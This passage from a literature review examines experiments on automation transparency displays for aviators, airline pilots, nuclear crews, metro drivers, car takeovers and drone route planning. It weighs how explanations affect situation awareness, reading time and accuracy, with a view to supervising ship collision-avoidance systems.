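| Level 1 SA | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Level 2 SA | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Level 3 SA | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
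| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

The type of handoff mattered most for level 2 SA. Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the switch themselves. This is not surprising, because one question was which jobs had been automated during the previous round, and those who had made the switch had good reason to remember. The transparent display lowered level 2 SA by 0.13 with forced handoffs but only 0.03 with voluntary ones, so an explanation seems to be a poor substitute for making the decision.

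Average scores for level 3 SA (projection) were much higher with the transparent display than with the opaque one, 0.63 against 0.29 across both types of handoff. In the text of their report, however, Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays improved projection. They also fitted a formula to identify which display an aviator had used from the aviator's scores. A high level 3 score indicates the transparent display and a high level 2 score the opaque one, which is consistent with the averages but not with the text.

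The same problem affects the report's main finding, that transparency raised workload by making aviators worse at multitasking and at watching the lights. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores before the analysis so that higher numbers always meant more workload. With the reversal undone, as in the table, both scores are significantly better with the transparent display. The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

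Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. Voluntary handoffs have good support. The case for opaque displays rests on the level 2 scores and on conclusions that the report's own averages contradict, so it is weak unless those averages are wrong.

Even the gain in level 3 SA may not mean much. One level 3 question was how many seconds remained until the next workload questionnaire, which appeared every 30 seconds. A person with a good sense of time could answer this well without knowing what the automation would do next.

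The study also doesn't show whether the panel slowed the aviators down. The program timed their responses to the lights and radio calls but combined these times with accuracy into a single score for each job. Nobody measured how long the aviators took to read the panel or respond to a suggested handoff.

### Airline pilots finding somewhere to land

An older NASA experiment used a display much closer to a ship's risk analysis, because it showed the software's estimate of how likely a plan was to go wrong. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) describes tests with 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flight hours. Each pilot played a ground operator who supports aircraft with reduced crews, a job that did not yet exist.

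Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure. In each, six aircraft needed somewhere to land, and planning software recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. The software compared runways within 200 nautical miles by weather, terrain, runway length, crosswind and the number of people living under the approach path.

The simplest display showed the recommended runway with its length, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the probability of landing on the first attempt (for example, 55%). The third also gave reasons for each phase of the flight. With all three, pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts behind the recommendation, or ask the software about other airports.

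Half of the aircraft had a good option, with a success probability of at least 80%. For the other half, the best available runway had a success probability of only 40% to 65%. The table shows how often pilots looked into airports other than the recommended one.

| | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

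Pilots who saw only the recommendation looked for alternatives equally often for safe and risky aircraft, so they apparently did not notice which ones were in trouble. When the probability was on screen, they stopped looking for alternatives for many of the safe aircraft but kept looking for the risky ones. In a scenario with three safe and three risky aircraft, this means looking for alternatives for about 3.4 aircraft instead of 4.4.

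Pilots also checked the data behind the recommendations less often when they saw the probability. They checked it more than 60% of the time with the simplest display, but with the probability shown, they checked it 28% to 34% of the time for low-risk aircraft and 41% to 44% for high-risk ones. The software always recommended the runway that was best by its own calculations, so the experiment can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

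The written reasons made almost no difference to either kind of checking. Showing how a score was calculated saved time in the two-plan experiments, but those participants had to check the information, while the NASA pilots could accept the probability without checking it. The written reasons may also have been poor explanations, since one pilot, interviewed afterwards, suggested improving the software's decisions with essentially the method it already used.

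According to the paper's abstract, pilots agreed with the software more often when it was more transparent, but this effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, between 73% and 95%. Pilots did report significantly more trust with the fuller displays.

Sadler and colleagues reported no times, although the system logged when each request and diversion occurred, so they could have calculated how long each decision took. They write that pilots put much less time and effort into aircraft with a low risk rating, but they infer this from the number of checks. Fewer checks probably did save time, since the pilots complained about how many menus they had to open, but the probability and reasons took time to read, and the net effect is unknown. The experiment did not test situation awareness, though the pilots' searches suggest that the probability helped them see which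 aircraft needed attention.

### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that automation could make nuclear power plants cheaper to run and help extend their lives, but that operators have to be able to understand and predict what it does. Skraaning and Jamieson had already tested transparency on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and the behaviour of its systems. This was the closest to real work of all the settings in this section.

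Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the displays showed what small automatic devices around the plant were doing, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock might stop a pump from starting while a valve is closed. If the display shows this, an operator who presses "start" and sees nothing happen can go straight to the valve instead of having to work out the cause.

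In the third experiment, a software agent carried out the steps of operating procedures that the crew would otherwise perform. Separate displays showed the agent's activity.

Transparency improved the crews' performance in the first two experiments but not in the third. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that what works for a plant's components will also work for agents.

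The difference has several possible explanations, which the experiments cannot separate because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. One is that an agent is harder to explain than an interlock. An interlock is either blocking the pump or not, so a single symbol can explain it. An agent working through a procedure has a history, a current step and a plan, and the crew has to compare all of these with the state of the plant. Crews may also have had trouble with the separate displays, as students may have had in the second base-defence study. Or the change of role may have caused the problem, because a crew that no longer carries out the steps has to follow the agent's work.

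A ship's collision-avoidance system takes over the navigator's own work, like the agent in the third experiment, but the mark beside a dangerous ship is more like the symbol beside a blocked pump. Putting the risk analysis on the radar picture, as van de Merwe's group did, can avoid the third experiment's problem if the cause was the separate displays, but it may not help if the cause was the crew's new role.

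Skraaning and Jamieson summarise their results as overall human performance, without separate figures for situation awareness or time. Their experiments are therefore useful evidence on which forms of transparency help professionals, but not on how much time they add.

### A metro driver's display with a countdown

An experiment on urban rail in China measured both SA and reaction times. The 32 participants, aged 20 to 23, came from the same group of trained railway personnel. They operated a simulated train on Chengdu's Metro Line 9, using a joystick, two buttons and a screen that showed video from the real line. As on many metros, the train mostly drove itself. The driver started it from each station, opened and closed the doors, watched the track and took over when something went wrong.

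The first of three displays showed what the train was doing and what the driver had to do, such as switching to automatic mode. The second added reasons, for example that the train ahead was closer than the safe braking distance. The third added predictions, including a countdown to the end of each phase and a five-second warning before a change of mode. The designers chose five seconds based on research on takeovers in cars.

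Each participant drove for about half an hour with each display. During one fault, modelled on a rear-end collision in Beijing in December 2023, the train got too close to the one ahead. The system first prompted the driver to slow down and then to make an emergency stop. In another event, an object appeared on the track and the system gave no warning.

| | Feedback only | With reasons | With reasons and predictions |
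|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking on command | 1.66 s | 1.68 s | 1.10 s |
| Emergency braking on command | 1.51 s | 1.43 s | 0.77 s |
| Braking for an unannounced object | 1.41 s | 1.39 s | 1.52 s |
| Average workload rating | 3.46 | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| Time looking at the display | 95 s | 105 s | 179 s |

Drivers responded much faster to braking commands when they were given predictions. At 60 km/h, they would start braking about 9 metres earlier than with feedback alone in ordinary braking, and about 12 metres earlier in an emergency. Giving reasons without predictions made no significant difference.

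However, the clock started when the system gave the command, and drivers with the fullest display already knew that a command might be coming. Their shorter times therefore do not mean that they understood the situation faster. The early warning is still a benefit because the train stops sooner, but drivers do not get it when the system has not detected the danger. Drivers with predictions took about a tenth of a second longer to brake for the unannounced object, although this difference was not significant.

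Another risk was that the predictions would make drivers brake unnecessarily. In one event, the gap to the train ahead shrank but never became unsafe. Only the fullest display gave a warning, and no driver braked unnecessarily because of it.

Drivers reported significantly higher workload with the fullest display, mostly because of greater mental demand and effort. Van de Merwe's navigators reported no such increase, but they had no time limit.

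### Foreseeing more and noticing less

To measure SA, the researchers covered the screen twice during each drive and asked two questions per level each time. With predictions, level 3 SA was significantly higher, but level 1 SA was significantly lower than with either of the other displays. Level 2 SA did not change. Total SA did not differ significantly between the displays, so a single score would have hidden both effects. Each driver answered only four questions per level for each display, which is enough to reveal a pattern across 32 people but not to measure it precisely.

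The extra information helped drivers predict what would happen next but did not improve their understanding of it. As in the ship studies, they may simply have read the forecast off the screen.

The loss at level 1 is harder to explain. The obvious cause is that drivers are not watching the track while they read a display. Eye-tracking data from 28 of the drivers support this. Per drive, these drivers looked at the fullest display for 84 seconds longer than at the simplest one. They looked at it more often, but each fixation (a moment when the eyes rest on one spot) lasted about as long as with the simplest display.

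But 84 seconds is a small part of a half-hour drive. Drivers spent about 5% of the time looking at the simplest display and 10% looking at the fullest, so in principle they could watch the track for most of the drive. The timing of the glances may matter more than their total length, because the display changes when the train is about to brake, enter a station or get too close to another train, which is also when there is most to see outside.

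Interviews with the drivers suggest another cause. With the simpler displays, they looked for bends, signals and platforms, compared what they saw with what they expected, and judged whether the train was behaving normally. With the fullest display, some waited for the next message instead, and assumed there was no problem if the system reported none. These drivers can look straight at a signal without taking it in, because they no longer use it to judge the train's behaviour. Eye tracking would still record that they were looking at the track.

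If the main cause is lost viewing time, a shorter message or a better position on the screen should help. But if drivers have stopped searching, a display that is easier to read could give them even less reason to look outside. The experiment does not show which cause matters more, and both may have contributed.

In interviews, six railway experts suggested improvements to the fullest display. It mixed speeds, distances and times, so drivers had to convert one into another. Showing how far the train had departed from its plan might be simpler. The display also included things drivers can see through the window, such as the distance to a station. Removing these would save reading time and leave drivers a reason to look out.

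The drivers preferred the middle display, which showed reasons but no predictions. They also trusted the automation most when they used this display, although it improved neither their situation awareness nor their braking.

This kind of loss is hard to detect with a prepared traffic situation. Van de Merwe's navigators had nothing else to watch while they read the analysis, so reading it took time but did not make them miss anything. A train driver who spends the same time reading has less time to watch the track. A supervisor of several ships would probably face a similar problem, and an SA test with questions only about the ship on the screen would not measure the supervisor's awareness of the others.

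## Road vehicles and drone traffic

The designers of the metro display based its five-second warning on research with cars, where a driver may have less than ten seconds to take over. A navigator who sees a conflict twenty minutes ahead loses little time by reading a risk analysis before acting, but a driver could use up much of the available time reading the same analysis.

### Seven seconds before a collision

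In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a video or make a phone call. When the car cannot handle a situation, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a short message. The time budget is the time from this request until the car reaches the danger, and the takeover time is the part of it that the driver uses to take back control.

Researchers differ in when they stop timing a driver's response. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and counted the time up to the driver's first deliberate input, generally turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. Others stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, which is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones. A study that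 times this first movement could therefore miss a display's effect on how quickly people work out what to do.

Across 520 cases from the literature, the review reports study averages for takeover time from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, give a mean of 1.14 seconds. Some drivers need much longer than average, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for them. Takeovers also took longer in heavy traffic in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, where young drivers with no other task needed 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 in light traffic.

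Whatever remains of the budget after the takeover is the buffer, in which the driver has to brake or steer clear. If a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v and the driver takes control with b seconds left, the obstacle is a distance vb away. Stopping in that distance requires a steady deceleration of

v²/(2vb) = v/(2b)

so halving the buffer doubles the braking needed. At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) with a budget of seven seconds, a driver who takes over after two seconds has to brake at 2.8 m/s², which is moderate. If reading an explanation adds two seconds, the figure rises to 4.6. A driver who takes six seconds would need 13.9, more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver.

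*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used the same speed and time budget in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 57 drivers were doing a memory task when they heard three beeps and saw the words "Please Take Over!", seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead. They had to pull out, pass it and return to their lane. Each driver did this nine times, with varying traffic density and memory task difficulty. In denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer in time to a collision and felt more at risk.

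The drivers' safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about five to six seconds, which in this experiment meant taking over within one to two seconds. Because the time budget never changed, a longer buffer always meant a quicker takeover. Skilled drivers may be both quicker and smoother, so the result does not show that giving a slow driver more time would help as much.

According to the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers given less time to take over react sooner but worse, because they tend to overreact. More time leads to slower takeovers and better driving, but the benefit levels off and eventually reverses, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. A display that shortens takeover time might therefore only be hurrying people. One remedy is to score speed and quality separately, as *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated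 Driving* (2025) does by measuring reaction time, the driver's own opinion of the takeover, and objective signs of its quality.

### Seeing what the car has missed

A takeover request helps only if the car detects the problem. In partially automated cars, which drivers must watch all the time, the software may fail to detect a pedestrian and continue without warning, which researchers call a silent failure.

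In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays for such failures with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. The displays appeared over the view of the road throughout the drive. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, for example blue for pedestrians and red for vehicles and obstacles. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

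Every driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. No alarm sounded, but the failure was visible on the displays, where the pedestrian had no box or the green line ran straight through the pedestrian's position. The green circles on van de Merwe's ship display serve the same purpose as the boxes, but his experiment did not test whether navigators would notice a missing circle.

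After each event, the drivers rated their own situation awareness. Those who saw only the boxes rated it 0.61 points higher than those who saw nothing, on a scale with a maximum of 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes removed most of this gain. The path did raise trust. Trust, rated from 0 to 91, was about 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with both displays than with neither. This increase may not be a benefit, because the car had just missed six hazards.

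The drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed. The displays had no significant direct effect on success, and the final statistical model of how early drivers took over did not include them. Higher SA was associated with earlier takeovers, by about 0.16 seconds per point. Multiplying this by the boxes' effect on SA suggests that the boxes led drivers to take over about a tenth of a second earlier, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later in darkness, and more than a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view.

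Even that small gain is uncertain. The drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating, rather than better awareness leading to the takeover. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, because it had only 12 drivers per display, and Wang and colleagues calculated that this gave them a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. They believe the displays help indirectly, by improving SA. The results fit that view, but they could also fit a display that makes people feel better informed and changes little else.

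### Before the takeover or during it

The boxes and the path were on screen long before anything went wrong, so drivers could learn to read them while they still had time. Reading them takes attention throughout the journey, but takeover time does not include this because it is measured from the start of the emergency. An explanation that arrives with a takeover request, however, uses up some of the time the driver has to take over, and the driver has to look at it when there is most to see on the road.

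The best place for such a message depends on where the driver is looking. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 participants, in which the car asked drivers to take over while they were typing or searching a screen. One study compared takeover time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The other put the warning either in the driver's line of sight on the simulated road or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The researchers recorded reaction times, driving, eye movements, brain activity and workload ratings.

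For a takeover without a hazard in complex surroundings, they suggest a longer time budget and a warning on the windscreen. For a hazard in simple surroundings, they suggest a shorter budget and the lower display, which may work better because someone absorbed in a tablet may not notice a message on the windscreen. Both studies varied the place or timing of the warning but not how much explanation it contained, and timing stopped when the driver pressed a button on the wheel. They therefore provide little evidence about how long drivers would need to understand an explanation.

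A two-stage takeover request is a possible compromise. The first warning requires no action and the second asks the driver to take over, much like the metro display's notice before a change of mode. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which two-stage warnings improved SA and reduced stress compared with a single alert. A short explanation of the hazard would fit in the first warning. But a car that has not detected the hazard cannot give either warning, so only a continuous display can help in a silent failure.

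### Cameras and a vibrating vest

In an experiment from the same paper, 18 people at Cranfield University monitored a self-driving car and a drone in separate trials. Eight other vehicles surrounded the car, and 14 other drones surrounded the drone at three heights, all about 50 metres away. Up to three of them then approached at 15 metres per second, arriving in a little over three seconds.

In some trials, participants watched four camera feeds. In others, the screens were off, and a vest vibrated to show where the hazards were. A third set of trials used both the feeds and the vest. Participants then described the hazards they had noticed and filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

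Participants reported lower SA and higher workload with the drone than with the car. Across both vehicles, SA ratings were higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, whether or not the screens were on, and workload was no higher. The experiment varied the channel through which participants received information and was not designed to vary how much of a risk analysis they saw.

It may have done so by accident. The cameras showed every vehicle, and participants had to find the dangerous ones themselves, while the vest signalled the positions of the hazards. Part of the analysis was therefore already done for people using the vest, and they may have benefited from that rather than from the vibration. It would be useful to compare the vest with camera feeds that mark the same hazards. The SART ratings are also weak evidence of understanding, because the task may have felt less demanding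 in front of blank screens. The researchers did not measure how quickly anyone responded.

### Watching a route planner search

Another Delft group has studied how well people understand the software that plans a drone's route. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 non-experts how one of two planners works. Both planners look for a short path around obstacles, but they search in very different ways.

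The first, Theta*, divides the map into a grid. For each cell it has reached, it adds the length of the path so far to the straight-line distance still to go:

f = g + h

Theta* always continues from the cell with the lowest total f, and it straightens the path wherever there is a clear line of sight. Suppose one cell has g = 4 km and h = 5 km, so f = 9 km, and another on the far side of an obstacle has g = 3 km and h = 6.5 km, so f = 9.5 km. Theta* continues from the first cell. If the next cells on that route have f = 10 km, it switches to the second cell, which may be far away on the map.

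The second planner, Informed RRT*, samples random points and connects them into a tree until a branch reaches the target. After that, it samples only points that could give a shorter path, meaning those whose distances from the start and the target add up to less than the length of the best path found. These points lie inside an ellipse that shrinks as the best path gets shorter.

Zou and Borst designed six levels of detail. They dropped Level 0, which showed only the finished path, after trial runs because some people could not complete six levels in the time allowed. Each of the other levels added detail to the one before. Participants could move obstacles and watch the path change, and at every level they answered the same eight questions about how the planner worked.

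| Level | What it added | Correct, Theta* | Correct, Informed RRT* | Minutes, Theta* | Minutes, Informed RRT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limits of the search area | 32% | 47% | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 | The grid or random points | 42% | 53% | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| 3 | The places explored | 44% | 57% | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | The paths tried | 49% | 61% | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | An animation of the search | 54% | 63% | 7.9 | 11.2 |

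Understanding rose with the level of detail for both planners, though the differences between neighbouring levels were small. People also spent less time on the fuller displays. Practice could account for much of this fall in time and some of the gain in correct answers, because everyone went through the levels in the same order. By level 5 they had already seen the questions four times, and only the animation was new. A person who started at level 5 might well have needed longer than 13 minutes.

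In total, people took about 47 minutes to go from 32% to 54% correct with Theta*, and about 52 minutes to go from 47% to 63% with Informed RRT*. Even the animation added more than two minutes over level 4 for Informed RRT*, probably because people studied how the tree grew and reconnected itself. This kind of learning belongs in training, where a supervisor does it once, rather than during a watch.

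Some of the added detail confused people. Level 2 showed Theta*'s grid, which the path did not follow, and many participants had assumed until then that the planner worked from the corners of obstacles. In the animation, the cell that Theta* was working on seemed to jump about, for the reason in the example above, and some people concluded that the planner was random, although it is strictly predictable. The display also coloured whole cells although the planner works with single points, which led several participants to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Further detail usually cleared up the confusion, but a supervisor whose screen stopped at level 2 would not have seen it.

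Participants' confidence rose whether their answers were right or wrong. With Theta*, average confidence reached 75 out of 100 at level 5, where participants answered 54% of the questions correctly. Similarly, the drivers trusted the car more when they could see its plan. A display can increase people's confidence that they understand a system faster than it improves their understanding.

Showing a planner's workings can also slow the planner. On one set of game maps, saving every stage of the search as it happened added 69 times the original running time for A*, an older relative of Theta*. Recording only the essential data and rebuilding the search afterwards added about 20% before the path was ready. Experiments on transparency usually time only the person, but the planner's added time also delays a supervisor who has to wait for the explanation.

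### Keeping drones away from an airport

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, asked 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts to rate 20 pieces of information for supervising automated drone traffic near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Both groups preferred information about the route and its expected outcome, such as the predicted closest point of approach, to information about how the system searched for it. One controller wanted to know why the system gave a route and what its disadvantages were, but said, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful".

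Respondents were more interested in the planner's search when it had failed to find any route, and less interested when traffic was busy. The survey measured opinions without live traffic, but controllers in an earlier European project, ARTIMATION, reacted similarly. According to Zou and Borst, those controllers preferred to see only the proposed solution because of time pressure, and thought explanations were more useful during initial training. Professional controllers who tried an earlier Delft tower display, designed by Janisch, van Aken and Borst, found it useful to see each drone's priority and route.

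Drones make the CPA hard to judge by eye because they are much slower than other aircraft. Suppose a drone flies at 50 km/h and has to stay at least 1 km away from an airliner approaching at 250 km/h. The drone needs 144 seconds to cross the 2 km strip around the airliner's path, and in that time the airliner covers 10 km. An airliner almost 10 km away when the drone enters the strip can therefore still come within 1 km of it.

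Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, tested what supervisors look at when traffic is moving. Sixteen drone experts and researchers each completed eight five-minute runs with three or four crewed aircraft and 8 or 16 drones. The software rerouted drones to keep them 1 km from the aircraft, using an algorithm related to Theta* in half the runs and Informed RRT* in the rest. In half the runs, the software failed to find a route for one drone, and the participant had to solve the problem. Participants could use eight buttons to switch different kinds of information on and off.

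Participants kept the CPA on each drone's current route on display more than almost anything else, and many switched it on as soon as a run began. They opened the step-by-step search in only 8 of the 128 runs. When the software failed, they used two other displays more, which showed how far the drone could still fly on its battery and where the planner had already searched.

The second of these helped participants find a way out. In one failure, Informed RRT*'s tree showed that a headwind had kept all the branches to the left from crossing the aircraft's path, so a turn to the right looked more promising. Ten of the 16 participants preferred this planner, and they reported less workload with it in the hardest runs. They resolved the failure in nearly all the simpler runs and about 70% of the complex ones. Some got stuck in the complex runs, repeatedly taking control of the drone and handing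 it back to software that still had no route.

The experiment measured how long each display was on, which is a poor guide to how long people needed to understand it, because a participant could leave the CPA on for five minutes without reading it the whole time. Zou did not measure SA or decision time, and every participant could choose what to see, so the results cannot show whether the CPA display made anyone faster or better informed. The one hint about time is that participants opened the detailed figures behind the CPA less often in runs with a failure, probably because they were too busy with the stranded drone to read them.

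Several participants were puzzled about why the software had failed until they noticed on the map that a new aircraft's route crossed the drone's. A text message about the aircraft had already appeared in the corner of the screen, but participants often overlooked these messages because they were watching the map. Zou suggests marking such changes on the map itself.

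## Letting operators choose how much to see

If reading a risk analysis slows supervisors down, an obvious remedy is to let them open it only when they want it. Zou's study gave drone supervisors buttons for this but had no comparison group without them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, compared a free choice with fixed displays. They used the two-plan task, in which students accept or reject an adviser's choice of uninhabited vehicle. They expected choice to improve accuracy because people who ask for information presumably consider it worth having and should read it more carefully.

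### Asking for the bar graphs

The two displays were similar to those in the group's 2024 study. The high-transparency one added bar graphs showing how the adviser had reached its scores. The adviser was right in 80% of missions.

In the first experiment, 73 students each did 100 missions with a fixed display, half with the low display and half with the high one in random order, and 50 missions in which they chose the display. Every mission began with a six-second preview of the map and the weights of the criteria, without the vehicles' scores or the advice. The students rated how difficult the mission looked, then picked a display or, in the fixed missions, confirmed the one assigned to them. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide. Each mission was also labelled low-risk or high-risk. Wrong answers reduced a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and did so by more in high-risk missions.

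The second experiment, with 88 new students, had no preview, difficulty ratings or risk labels. Each student did 50 missions with the low display, 50 with the high one and 50 with a choice, in separate blocks. In the choice block the low display was the default, and students could add the graphs with one click at any point in the 30 seconds allowed.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
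| Missions in which students chose the graphs | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose them | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose them | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |
| Correct advice accepted | Least often with fixed low | Least often with fixed low |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
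| Time to a correct decision | No significant difference | Fixed high faster than fixed low; choice not clearly different from either |
| Workload | Higher with choice | No significant difference |

Giving students a choice made them accept more correct advice than the fixed low display did. In the first experiment, out of 40 correct recommendations, they accepted about 35 with the low display, 36 with a choice and 37 with the high display. But they also became more inclined to agree in general, as the bias c was −0.30 with the low display, −0.42 with a choice and −0.48 with the high display. They became no better at telling right advice from wrong, so choice seems to have had a similar but slightly weaker effect than the high display.

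One reason for the disappointing result is that the full display's graphs barely improved accuracy in this experiment even when they were always on screen, so letting people choose when to see them could hardly improve it either. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled the results of up to six of their experiments, depending on the measure. Across these, the fixed high display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload, but still did not help people reject wrong advice.

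In the first block of the second experiment, the three conditions did not differ in accuracy or speed. By the last block, students with the fixed high display were more accurate and faster than those with the fixed low display, while students with a choice did not differ clearly from either group. People apparently need practice to benefit much from the graphs, and someone who opens them in two out of five missions gets less practice.

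### Difficulty mattered and stakes did not

Students mostly asked for the graphs when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated mission difficulty at an average of 5.5 out of 10 when they then chose the graphs, and 3.9 when they didn't. In the second, 63% of the students who had used the graphs at least once said afterwards that they chose them for difficult missions, such as those where several environmental factors mattered or two criteria had similar weights.

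Students chose the graphs in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which is not a significant difference. This is surprising because Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), using the same kind of bonus in a similar task, found that people checked advice more often and rejected more wrong advice when more money was at stake. The students were also no slower and no more accurate in high-risk missions, so there is little sign that the label affected them, although Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the students thought the stakes too small to matter. Choices made for a few dollars of bonus are also weak evidence of what an officer would do with a ship at risk.

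### Knowing when to look

Choosing a display is a small task. In the first experiment, students reported more workload after the block with a choice, even though it was half as long as the fixed block. The extra workload did not appear in the second experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues think this may be because they measured workload differently in the two experiments. The design of the choice may also have mattered, since the first group had to choose before every mission and the second could ignore the button. If so, a sensible default would remove most of the extra workload.

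A default does not help people recognise when the adviser is wrong. The students in the first experiment chose a display before seeing any advice, so they could only go by how hard the mission looked. Those in the second could see the advice first, but the low display showed only how the adviser had weighted the criteria, not which environmental factors it had taken into account. If the adviser failed to account for rain on a vehicle's path in a mission that looked easy, students could notice the missing rain symbol only on the graphs, and a student who felt confident would have no reason to open them.

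An operator who opened the graphs in 43% of missions, with no sense of when the adviser was wrong, would see them for about four of the ten wrong recommendations in a block of 50. A supervisor of a more reliable system would probably open them less often. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Endsley in which people pay less attention to information about automation as it becomes more reliable. When the system made one of its rare errors, the supervisor would then not have opened the graphs for weeks.

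Effort probably explains much of the reluctance. Students in a pilot study were slow to ask for the graphs, so the researchers made them appear at once and without cluttering the screen. Even so, a fifth of the 161 students never used the graphs in the choice block. Those students may have saved less effort than they thought, because in the pooled results people with the graphs decided faster and reported less workload. Without the graphs, students had less to read but had to do the arithmetic themselves.

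This also limits what we can conclude about ships from the experiments. Van de Merwe's navigators took longer when the display included the system's reasoning, so they could have saved some time by closing it, whereas the two-plan students had no time to save this way. Because students opened the graphs mainly in harder missions, Tatasciore and colleagues could not determine whether opening them helped in those missions or whether students should have opened them more often.

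### The case for asking

The best evidence for transparency on request comes from *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020). According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants who could ask for information chose high transparency in 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than participants who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. But the comparison gives choice an advantage, because a display that forces people through every page is slower than one that shows everything at once and lets them look where they like.

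Professionals seem to want explanations at about the same times as the students did. Some of the ship's officers who tried explanations of avoidance manoeuvres had little use for them in a simple encounter but expected them to be more useful with several ships around. Skipping explanations in simple encounters is a reasonable way to save reading time, as long as the encounters really are simple. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*, warn that the amount of control operators want does not necessarily match what they need. They were writing about how much of a task to automate, but the warning seems to apply to displays too.

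Letting operators choose how much to see should work better when a failure is obvious. When Zou's software could not find a route for a drone, participants knew something was wrong and turned to the displays that could help. The supervisor of a collision-avoidance system has a similar reason to look when the system reports a lost radar signal, but not when it has misjudged another ship's speed.

Experienced operators might also choose better than students who were still learning the task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people who choose badly a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps adjusted to their record on earlier missions. They would still decide when to look, using the score as a guide.

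### Software that changes the display

The software can also choose how much to show. Researchers call a display adaptable if the person sets it and adaptive if the system does. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, reviewed 14 empirical papers and found that the emphasis had shifted from always showing a lot to adapting the display to the person. The companion review on oversight recommends that partly autonomous systems respond to the state of both the environment and the operator. It reviewed 12 earlier papers but did not test such a design, and it does not specify a sensor or a threshold.

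Zhang and colleagues go further and sketch an adaptive system for remote ship operators. It would take in three kinds of data:

- the ship's own status, including the CPA, the time until it occurs, the collision rules that apply, and how confident the system is in its sensors
- the surroundings, such as traffic density, visibility, weather and the quality of the communication link
- the operator, judged by how quickly they respond, how often they have intervened, and measures of workload, trust and SA

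One program would estimate the operator's state from these data. Another, the "explanation manager", would choose among an overview, the system's reasons, its uncertainty, alternative actions and a special explanation for emergency takeovers. It would also decide when and how to present the explanation. The first program would then use the operator's response in its next estimate.

Zhang and colleagues propose a general rule of matching the explanation to the risk and to the operator's state, but they give no thresholds and report no test of the framework. The missing thresholds matter because risk and workload often rise together. Suppose a supervisor is already dealing with one ship when a second gets into a conflict with three others, four minutes from the closest approach. A rule that shows more when risk is high would open the full analysis, while one that shows less when the operator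 is busy would close it. The emergency explanation is presumably meant for such a moment, but someone still has to decide when it replaces the others and what it leaves out.

### Adaptive displays tried with people

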